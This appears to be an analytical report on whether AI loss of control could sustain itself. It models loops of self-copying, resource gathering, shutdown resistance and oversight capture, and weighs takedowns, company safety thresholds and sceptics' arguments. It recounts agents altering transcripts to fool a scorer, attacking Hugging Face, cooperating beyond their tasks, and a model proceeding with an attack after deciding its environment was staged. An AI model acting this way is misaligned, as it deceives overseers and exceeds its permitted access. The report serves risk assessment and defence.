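The findings also show agents taking on one another's goals. Some took part in experiments that could help only the other agents, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Of the 100 agents sampled, 21 said they joined partly to help their peers or the group. A shared project can continue after any one agent has finished, as long as others keep arriving.

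This generosity had limits. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they believed they had already failed by seeing the answer in a way the scorer would reject. One agent proposed a risky experiment but withdrew when its own turn came, reasoning that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. The agents' cooperation seems to have come partly from training that rewarded teamwork, and it doesn't require any wish to survive or escape human control.

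### How far the records can be trusted

The agents also altered some of the records that investigators later read. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of their transcripts, at least 96, some recorded actions differed from what the agent had done. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but the alterations could also have misled a human reader.

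In their written reasoning, the agents openly discussed what they were doing, which gave the investigators an independent check on the altered entries. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier part of its transcript, though they could not rule out subtler changes.

OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the independent findings, since the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors used records other than those transcripts, but the two reports don't establish whether they did.

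The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the activity on the board, and they needed a third visit to raise this above 90%. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important redactions.

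They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, which ran to many millions of words. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but acknowledge that they might have missed it. The broad story is still fairly secure because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own investigation support one another, but claims about what the agents did *not* do are less certain.

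### How close was this to a lasting loss of control?

A few days after the investigation came out, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also expected that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would be capable of setting up a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running inside an AI company without its knowledge.

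Such a group could interfere with the systems meant to detect it, and could recruit newer models as the company trained them. Those models could then help the group hide and grow. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might come to control the development of later models and eventually gain power outside the company.

At first, this process would depend on the company's computing, much as the July agents did. It would become more self-sustaining once the rogue agents could launch others or influence the training of their successors. In the incident, agents recruited newcomers and a later model reused what earlier ones had left, but there is no example of agents launching their own successors. That step would end the group's dependence on runs started by people.

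Cotra's "more than 50%" is based on an impression of how quickly the behaviour had worsened, and nobody has a scale to measure this. One reader of the post doubted that most of the ways AI could seize power would be available within six months. Another thought Cotra was predicting only the first step by then, a hidden deployment, and Cotra's later additions to the post support this interpretation. A third wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for systems that might simply be trying very hard to complete a task.

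Cotra agrees that the agents showed little interest in deceiving people, and calls this one of the most comforting features of the case. On 19 July they were so conspicuous that OpenAI's monitoring noticed them. But Cotra suspects they ignored people only because what they had read about the test described an automated scorer. If they had read that people would check their work, they might have put the same effort into hiding from people.

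## Adding up the loops and the forces that oppose them

OpenAI was able to end the July incident because the agents were running on its own machines. If agents were spread across other people's machines, many more people would have to act to stop them, and some of the measures OpenAI used would get weaker as the agents multiplied.

The separate tests of money, copying and resistance to shutdown also leave out how one loop can strengthen another, so an assessor has to consider all the loops and restoring forces together.

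### Which restoring forces keep up with growth?

A restoring force that removes a fixed share of the agents keeps up with growth, but one that removes a fixed number falls behind. A team that can clean 50 machines a day clears half of a network of 100 machines daily, but only 0.5% of a network of 10,000. If the network grows by 10% a day, the team can shrink it only while it has fewer than 500 machines.

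Detection gets easier as agents multiply. If defenders have a 1% chance per day of noticing a given copy, they have about a 63% chance per day of noticing at least one of 100 copies. But someone has to be looking, and finding one copy doesn't reveal the rest. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Neither would reveal an altered open-weight model on a stranger's computer.

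Revoking access can stop any number of agents at once if they share an account or a supplier. If they have separate accounts at many companies, the work grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a self-copying population has spread across organisations, nobody has the authority to shut it down everywhere. It suggests that organisations set limits in advance on the number of agents, their computing and their total spending. A cap of 1,000 agents has no effect until the population reaches that size, when stopping growth is most needed. The cap doesn't bind agents that have left the organisation's systems.

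A careless seller can undermine other computing providers' identity checks, but it has a limited number of servers, so a growing population of agents would have to approach more careful sellers. The scarcity of suitable hardware also limits growth more as agents use up the machines that are easiest to obtain. This hardware limit will probably weaken over the years because smaller models are getting better. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, widely available hardware.

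A software patch protects every machine that installs it, however many agents there are, though not against agents that switch to a different flaw.

Defenders can also use AI. If both sides have equally capable models, the side with more computing power and lawful access to the machines should have an advantage. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, applies this argument to an AI built to hunt rogue agents. The hunting AI could run in data centres while the rogue agents had to find computing power on scattered devices. Its advantage would shrink if the rogue agents captured data centres, or if it had the same fault as the agents it was hunting.

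### What takedowns have achieved

Police and technology companies have spent years removing criminal networks from the internet, with mixed results. This work is the closest thing to a track record for removing rogue agents.

In early March 2026, Europol and Microsoft announced that they had seized 330 web domains belonging to Tycoon 2FA, a service that helps criminals steal logins. A dozen companies and police in six countries took part, SecurityWeek reports. According to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, activity fell to 25% of its previous level for two days and then recovered.

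Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* suggests a different history. Attempts against a group of Okta's customers had already fallen from 11,199 in July 2025 to 885 in the month before the takedown, and they rose in the weeks after it. Anyone judging a takedown by one company's figures could therefore badly misread its effect.

Services that flood websites with traffic for a fee have also recovered quickly from takedowns. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one whose domain the FBI seized in December 2018. Three days later, its replacement domain was among the million most popular sites. Someone had registered the new domain in June and left it unused until the takedown, and customers' old passwords still worked there.

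*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines a larger campaign against such services, which began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had almost no visible effect, and the overall reduction lasted six weeks at most. Sites that reappeared under new names still lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, so the campaign hurt individual sellers much more than it hurt the market.

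Ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, have proved somewhat easier to stop. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), followed 17 groups after police or others acted against them. Seven stopped, eight continued and two took new names. Those that continued usually had fewer victims than before. Of the measures taken, seizing the server where a group published stolen data was most often followed by the group's disappearance, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed had expected it to be only symbolic.

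These figures probably overstate the effect of the interventions, because ransomware operations often end without intervention. Meurs and colleagues cite an average lifespan of 70 days for a ransomware strain in 2022. New groups also replace old ones. Google Cloud reports that several leading groups had disappeared or been badly weakened, yet ransomware sites listed a record number of victims in 2025 as two other groups expanded. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, therefore recommends judging effects on one group separately from effects on the whole criminal market.

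Some campaigns have had larger effects. A speaker quoted in ITPro's *Can cyber group takedowns last?* says that criminal misuse of one security tool fell by 80% after companies and police took down 600 servers and 200 domains. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four botnets (networks of hijacked devices) with more than three million devices between them, and that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator of one of them, Kimwolf, two months later.

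The lake model helps explain why results differ so much. Seizing domains reduces the stock once, like pumping phosphorus out of a lake, and the network grows back if the gain is still above 1. An arrest, a patch or a lasting identity check can reduce the gain.

Criminal networks usually have people outside the seized machines who can rebuild them. A population of agents without an operator would have nobody to do this, so it may recover less easily than criminal networks have after past takedowns. But agents that prepare backups may recover more easily than those networks did, since a spare domain was enough to bring one criminal service back in three days.

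Takedowns may also begin only once a population is large, and may then be too slow to contain it. Meurs and colleagues found that police were more likely to act against groups with many victims, and noted that attacks are much easier to scale up than policing. They recommend frequent small interventions of different kinds over a single large one.

### RAND's options for a global emergency

Vermeer examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that threatens imminent catastrophe and has spread, or is about to spread, around the world. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Its results therefore apply to a very late stage, after most ordinary restoring forces have failed.

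| Option | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses | Massive damage to power and communications; risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly uncertain, since buildings shield many computers |
| Disabling internet routing or the address system | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | Might slow the AI's spread; a capable AI might find other routes |
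| Disconnecting major internet exchanges and undersea cables | Similar disruption, and work for thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Would probably slow traffic without stopping it |
| Self-copying software that uses up the rogue AI's computing | Could itself escape control | Speculative; a capable AI might remove it |
| An AI that hunts and removes the rogue AI | Could itself escape control or cause unintended harm | Speculative, but defenders could give it far more computing |

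Vermeer estimates that a strong enough pulse from one explosion would reach about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other countries might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. People would also lose much of the equipment they needed to keep fighting the AI.

An internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. Gruetzemacher describes the risk of a restart, so the shutdown might have to last until the removal was complete, which would prolong the damage.

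Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The AI tools look more promising than the others but aren't usable yet. Vermeer recommends agreeing on plans with other countries before a crisis, so that coordinated local action could replace drastic action by one country. Vermeer also puts great weight on preventing such a crisis.

RAND's work on emergency preparedness deals with earlier stages. Somani and colleagues found that published safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly, and that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting. These measures are much cheaper than anything in the table, and they would mostly work by shortening delays.

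### How two fading loops can sustain each other

The combined effect of several loops is easiest to see with two. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each covers one round of fixed length, say a week. "Copies" are agents on machines they have borrowed or broken into. "Funded servers" are machines rented with the agents' earnings, and each server counts as one unit with whatever runs on it.

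| In one round | New copies | New funded servers |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy produces | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Each funded server produces | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each loop would fade if it ran alone, because each copy produces only 0.6 new copies and each funded server pays for only 0.5 new funded servers. But funded servers also produce copies, and copies earn money that pays for servers.

Suppose a population starts with 100 copies and no funded servers, and each copy or server lasts only one round. After one round there are 60 copies and 40 servers, after two there are 56 and 44, and the numbers settle near 55.6 and 44.4. The total stays at 100 because each copy or server produces exactly one new item, counting both kinds, so the combined gain is exactly 1.

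Following a single copy gives the same answer. The copy, its copies, their copies and so on add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 copies. At 0.4 servers each, these fund one server. That server and its successors add up to two servers, which at 0.5 copies each produce one copy, so the original copy has replaced itself through the other loop.

For the general rule, let A be new copies per copy, B new copies per server, C new servers per copy and D new servers per server. The combined gain is:

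G = [A + D + √((A − D)² + 4BC)] ÷ 2

With the figures in the table, G = (1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1. If A and D are both below 1, the pair fades when B × C is smaller than (1 − A) × (1 − D). That is, the product of the loops' effects on each other must be smaller than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here both products are 0.2, so the pair is exactly on the border between fading and growing.

Raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the combined gain to about 1.04. The population then doubles roughly every 17 rounds, although neither loop has become stronger by itself. If defenders removed copies and servers faster, so that each produced half as much before removal, all four figures would halve and the gain would fall to about 0.52. After ten rounds, less than 0.2% of the population would be left.

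At a gain of 1.04, cutting all four figures by 5% is enough to make the population shrink. Defenders could also make it shrink by breaking either link between the loops. If computing providers stopped the copies from renting servers, for example, C would fall to zero and the gain to 0.6. After a single raid that removed 75% of the copies and servers, by contrast, the population would grow back in about 33 rounds.

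Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases that pass between two kinds of host, such as people and mosquitoes. It also suits software, since researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic with a reproduction number (*Reachability, Not Observation*, 2026). For three or more loops, the table gains a row and a column for each additional loop, and a computer can calculate the combined gain, which is the table's largest eigenvalue.

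We can often count resistance to shutdown and capture of oversight as longer survival. If agents lasted 10% longer and so produced 10% more of everything, the pair with a gain of 1 would rise to 1.1. An error of 10% in all four figures would have the same effect. Nobody can estimate the figures for real agents nearly that precisely. The estimates for the copying loop alone ranged from well below 1 to well above 10, depending on how easily agents find suitable machines.

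### When larger groups succeed more often

The table assumes that an agent produces as much in a large population as in a small one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) studies what could happen if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often.

In their model, cooperation can create a threshold population, much like the threshold stock in the lake model. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it occurs in animals that survive better in groups.

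In one example, a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance of success per attempt but needs 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. The group would reach the 20% threshold at about 463 agents, so a laboratory that tested only 16 would miss it.

The threshold is very sensitive to the benefit of cooperation. Doubling the parameter that measures this benefit lowers the threshold to about 86, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current systems are near any threshold. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, but that its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16. They recommend increasing group size gradually in controlled environments and measuring how success changes.

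Their model also makes two assumptions that favour growth. The first is that agents are lost at the same rate however many there are, though Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that larger groups might be easier to detect. In the example, a group of 10,000 succeeds about 28% of the time. If it lost agents 1.5 times as fast as a small group, it would have to succeed 30% of the time to avoid shrinking. The second assumption is that one success lets every member add agents. If a success gave access to a fixed number of machines instead, losses would eventually catch up with additions and the population would stop growing.

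### Errors that change the answer

An assessor can easily count one loop twice, because a copy running on a rented server could go in either column. Suppose two thirds of the 0.6 new copies per copy run on the new servers that the assessor already counted as the 0.4. Counting each of those copies only once lowers A to 0.2 and the combined gain from 1 to about 0.82.

Assuming that success in a test means success in the field can cause a larger error. If real defences halved the number of new copies that copies and servers could make, the same pair would have a gain of about 0.73. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, since evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. Defenders can make the same mistake by treating the number of domains they seize as proof that a takedown worked.

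Some forecasts assume that defenders don't adapt. Suppose better models raise all four figures by 10% a month, starting from a gain of 0.52. If defenders do nothing new, the gain passes 1 in the seventh month. If they find ways to cut the figures by 10% a month over the same period, the gain never passes 1. But their methods can become less effective, as the second wave of seizures in the campaign against attack services suggests.

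But defenders do not always act. They may lack the authority or be unsure whether an incident is serious, like the OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop a run in June. They may also fear the damage a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order one.

If the loops are weak, defenders don't have to act in every round. Halving all four figures in one round out of 16 is just enough to keep the population from growing at a gain of 1.04, but at a gain of 1.5, even halving them every second round isn't enough.

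Delays in detection matter for the same reason. Over ten rounds without a response, a population with a gain of 1.04 grows by about half, while one with a gain of 2 grows about a thousandfold. Delays matter even more when defenders have limited capacity. A team that can clean 50 machines a day could shrink a network of 100, but if the network first grows by 10% a day for 17 days, it will be gaining machines faster than the team can clean them.

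A delay can include the time needed to work out who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack, participants played senior advisers to the American president. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. The organisers chose that delay, so it isn't a measurement, but OpenAI also learned of the July attack about a week after Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents.

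Gruetzemacher thinks some accidental losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For these he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems by default. Automatic disconnection would be riskier for whole power grids or national networks, where a false alarm could do enormous harm.

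### Will the restoring forces win?

Restoring forces seem most likely to win against agents that need data centres. Lawful companies control most of the world's computing, and they can cut power, revoke accounts and give their own AI systems far more hardware than an escaped agent could find. Agents in real businesses have so far lost money even before paying for computing. If a loop is near the border between fading and growing, modest improvements in several defences can be enough to make it fade, even if defenders don't know which one made the difference.

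The opposing argument depends on agents spreading beyond those companies. Air and colleagues warn that there would then be "no single off switch" for a scattered population of agents that nobody owns. Millions of device owners would have little reason to look for a slow program that did them no obvious harm. Agents are also improving quickly, while international agreements take years.

People also disagree about how much improved defences could help against much more capable systems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The essay supports the attempt but expects it to be difficult. If the optimists are right, the same safeguards would also work against attacks by people using AI.

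For today's agents, the first case is more convincing. Most of them depend on hardware or hosted models that companies can withdraw, and copying has succeeded most often in experiments that removed the main obstacles. The second case will get stronger if small models keep improving and can run on devices that nobody checks.

Restoring forces could also stop a population from growing without eliminating it. Detection and scarce hardware hold back large populations much more than small ones, so they could leave the agents at a steady level, like a worm on machines that people clean but don't patch. To end such a population, defenders have to keep its gain below 1 even when it is small and its agents are hardest to notice. One police officer interviewed by Meurs and colleagues said ransomware groups with fewer than about 20 victims were "not that interesting".

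## Which feedbacks current threat assessments treat as plausible

Governments, research institutes and AI companies have published many assessments of the risk of losing control over AI, and nearly all name abilities that could drive one of the loops, such as self-replication or resistance to shutdown. Few claim that a loop would sustain itself, and they give no figures for calculating a loop's gain.

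### Six feedbacks in five assessments

The table below compares five assessments from 2026. Bengio and colleagues published theirs in February. The Institute for Security and Technology published its warning scale the same month and later applied it to the summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, appeared in July and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The other two are company policies, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

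For the first three, the table covers the passages on loss of control. For the companies, it covers the tiers or thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

| Feedback | Bengio and colleagues | Institute for Security and Technology | Singapore AI Safety Institute | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Partly present in tests | Present | Present | Plausible later | Not discussed |
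| Copying | Partly present in tests | Present in tests | Present in tests | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Resistance to shutdown | Present in tests | Present | Present in tests | Plausible later | Not discussed |
| Oversight capture | Present in tests | Present | Present | Plausible later | Plausible in the near term |
| Transmission to later models | Not discussed | Plausible later | Not discussed | Not discussed | Plausible in the near term |
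| Dependence | Early signs, under another heading | Plausible later | Plausible later | Not discussed | Named as a condition |

"Present" here means that the assessment reports the ability or behaviour, not a working loop. None of the five assessments rates a feedback as doubtful. Bengio and colleagues briefly report that some experts are doubtful, arguing that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

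Bengio and colleagues exclude passive loss of control from their chapter on loss of control and discuss reliance on AI as a threat to human autonomy. They cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of AI's introduction. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results support one link in the dependence loop, from using AI to losing skill or vigilance. They don't show whether people who have lost skill then hand more work to AI, which the loop also requires.

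Other assessments cover many of the same topics. In 2025, Somani and colleagues called loss of control "increasingly plausible", citing warning signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They also found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control.

The European Union's code of practice has the longest list of possible causes of loss of control. As quoted by Barrett and colleagues, it includes self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes of goal, and the autonomous creation of AI models. Stix and colleagues explain that companies covered by the code have to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 also includes loss of control among the incidents that leading developers should report.

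Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in September 2025 to cover misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Institute for Security and Technology sees this as a change from treating such behaviour as theoretical to setting rules against it.

The concern about AI systems copying themselves and acquiring resources extends beyond Western institutions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, warned that future AI systems might do both and try to take control from people. Researchers from Chinese companies and institutes, including Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab, also contributed to the Singapore document, though as individuals.

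### From an ability to a loop

The Singapore document comes closest to describing a resource loop in existing systems. Its contributors cite the projects Conway and Moltbook and report that agents have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers "to keep themselves running". They add that scientists have credible fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

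An invasive species is a good image for a self-sustaining population because it spreads without further releases. But the passage doesn't compare earnings with costs, so we can't tell whether an agent covered all of its bills or only some. The same contributors conclude that current abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. They describe the copying experiments as early evidence about separate abilities, which seems right, since the experiments included neither defenders nor a search for suitable machines.

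OpenAI describes something similar as a future possibility. A model in the highest of its three loss-of-control tiers could work on its own for long periods and "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Its gain would then stay above 1 even while people tried to reduce it. The tier defines an ability that would call for stronger safeguards and is not a forecast that any model will reach it.

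Anthropic focuses more on oversight and later models. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through irreversible sabotage. It expects the threshold to apply at first mainly inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

In the same policy, Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. This is consistent with the oversight loop, and it suggests that people might be able to reverse sabotage they discover. But discovery may come too late if the faulty model has already trained others, or if people have deleted the older model they would need to start over.

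On its warning scale, the Institute for Security and Technology describes an incident as beyond reversible intervention once people can't restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". But a loss of control that people can end by destroying equipment is expensive, not permanent. The scale also ranks incidents largely by how widespread and harmful they are, so a small population of agents that nobody could remove might rank below a large one that a single company could switch off.

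Gruetzemacher is the most explicit about duration. He expects scenarios in which regaining control is impossible to be "locked-in indefinitely", although he thinks they could vary in severity. But a loss of control that can't be reversed is indefinite by definition, and his claim doesn't explain what would keep any particular scenario going.

### Why copying left the companies' thresholds

Air and colleagues point out that two leading developers have reduced the formal role of self-replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's original policy treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. In 2024, version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in February 2026, version 3.0 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

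Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic gives two reasons for the new approach. The first is that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, so Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The second is that it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe.

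Those reasons explain why the policy became more flexible, but not why copying in particular was dropped. It may have been dropped because the new thresholds concern abilities that could lead fairly directly to a catastrophe, whereas an agent that copies itself may do little harm. That would be a sensible way to rank dangers by severity, but not by how long they would last. Three months later, Anthropic's own researchers took copying more seriously, advising people to prepare for replicators that live on household devices and might be permanent.

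OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "tracked" categories, for which the company sets thresholds and requires safeguards before release, and "research" categories, which it studies further. Self-improvement is tracked, partly because it could create new challenges for human control. In April 2025, OpenAI made autonomous replication a research category, explaining that the areas in that group could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

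A capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. As The Decoder summarises them, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication probably fell short partly on measurability, because OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for its research categories. That reason is weaker now that Palisade's May 2026 experiments have measured the whole copying process, though only against convenient targets.

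People interpret OpenAI's change to its treatment of replication in opposite ways. Air and colleagues stress that replication no longer holds up a release. Some of the experts quoted by Fortune (2025) praised the update for putting more emphasis on replication, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented the research categories as an addition. Both readings have some basis, since OpenAI gave replication its own heading but attached no binding threshold to it. The first reading matters more to someone who wants to know what would stop a release.

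OpenAI has since confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. It wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the EU code. The newer framework's definition of loss of control closely follows the code's, but it omits self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes, which the code lists among the causes. It mentions self-improvement twice. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

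Another gap is that a permanent loss of control that does modest harm could go on for a long time without meeting the framework's measure of severe harm. That measure includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents that stole $1 million a week would need about 19 years to do $1 billion in damage, and even then the thefts might not count as one incident.

A threshold also has little effect if a company doesn't notice that a model has crossed it, or disagrees that it has. After the attack on Hugging Face, some experts argued that OpenAI's models might already have crossed one of the company's own red lines, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

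### Why the assessments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the assessments were written at different times. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) mentioned researchers who saw little progress towards the kinds of AI others feared. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described modest advances. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but still judged that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

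That judgment came three months before Palisade's unaided copying chain and five months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the same report, the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7 times between February and early December. The report's description of agents losing track of long tasks is therefore a poor guide to the end of 2026, though its caution about combining many abilities in the real world still applies.

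The assessments also have different purposes. A legal definition has to cover anything that might go wrong, so the EU code can list self-replication without an estimate of how likely it is. A company's threshold triggers expensive safeguards, so the company has a reason to include only dangers it can measure. The Singapore document sets research priorities, and a danger can be worth studying because it is uncertain. "Not discussed" in the table therefore doesn't mean a company considers a feedback impossible.

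The assessments that agree are not fully independent of each other. The Singapore document cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its view that current abilities are insufficient, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, sits on the Singapore steering committee. A Palisade researcher and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind contributed to the Singapore document, and Phuong also gave feedback on the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

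In August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated three sets of incidents Level 2 on its scale of zero to five, though such ratings involve some judgment. The incidents were the attack on Hugging Face, unauthorised access by Anthropic's Claude models during evaluations, and the agents' behaviour in AISI's tests. The institute found that all three sets involved the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

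The rating looks low by the institute's own criteria. Level 3 applies when two or more warning signs occur together in the same system, and the institute found three in AISI's most serious case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The institute may have chosen the lower rating because the incidents began in tests, but it also emphasised that they had affected real systems. Assessors who rely on the published level should therefore check how the institute reached it.

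### The sceptics' case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the best-known arguments against a lasting loss of control. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that however capable a system is, its power depends on the access, permissions and money it can get, and people can limit all of these.

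Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control doesn't depend entirely on giving AI systems the right goals. Engineers already use restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs to manage dangerous machines and untrusted software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these methods to improve as AI does, and much human work to shift towards supervising AI systems.

They also expect AI to spread slowly through the parts of the economy where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital or power company has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can hand important decisions to AI. People would then see and could correct many failures while the stakes were still low. If this is right, restoring forces would grow along with the use of AI.

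Commercial pressure should also help, because a system that pursued its instructions in ways its owner never intended would fail at ordinary tasks, and few customers would trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that AI systems can be misaligned, but they consider a catastrophe caused by misalignment speculative. They recommend making society more resilient, because this also helps against accidents and criminals. They oppose concentrating AI in a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

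In November 2025, they published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI soon escaping human control. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that AI matching or exceeding people at nearly all mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The sceptical argument is therefore a forecast about the pace of change, and the sceptics accept that faster progress could overturn it.

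Critics of the "rogue AI" label made a narrower argument about the 2026 events. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed careless engineering and said that "capability is not the same thing as intent". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read AISI's instructions to its agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes without breaking the rules.

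Another critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought the agents in Anthropic's incidents had simply done what people told them to do. Much of the evidence supports this. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. Anthropic found the problem in only six of 141,006 evaluation runs.

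But Claude also used its own judgment. In one run, it reasoned that its plan was "not okay" and would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. Along the way, it tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, so even a leading model could not easily obtain the resources it wanted.

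In October 2026, AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut considered full escape still hypothetical. The public record supports this view, since no published case shows agents supporting themselves on independent computing while people try to remove them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on runs OpenAI had started, and Palisade's chain ran on machines the researchers had prepared.

### How well the replies work

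The argument that slow adoption limits the risk is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system, but a developer can give thousands of agents access to its own machines in a day, as OpenAI did in July. This is why Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to appear first at companies like itself. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the early damage, but it wouldn't stop a fault from passing to the next model.

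Copying doesn't depend on adoption either. A worm can reach a new machine without anyone's approval, and a criminal who releases one has no customers to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience is the better answer to this threat, since patches and access controls work against a worm whatever its purpose.

Intent matters less for persistence than for blame. The Conficker worm persisted without any intentions. Agents that only do what people tell them can also keep a process going after people stop giving instructions, if they pass the instruction on as they did in Palisade's chain.

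Careless containment explains a lot about the summer's incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology found that in every case some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. This is the most encouraging explanation because developers can fix all three problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's contributors similarly judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

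Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and a government AI security institute all left such gaps within a few months. A security researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that some people had dismissed work on preventing escapes from test environments a year earlier as guarding against science fiction. If experts at leading organisations make these mistakes, less careful organisations probably will too.

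Haggstrom called the attack on Hugging Face the clearest warning shot so far that AI was approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. That is a reasonable reading of what the agents could do, but the attack isn't evidence that they could have kept going without OpenAI, and the sceptics are right to treat that as a separate claim.

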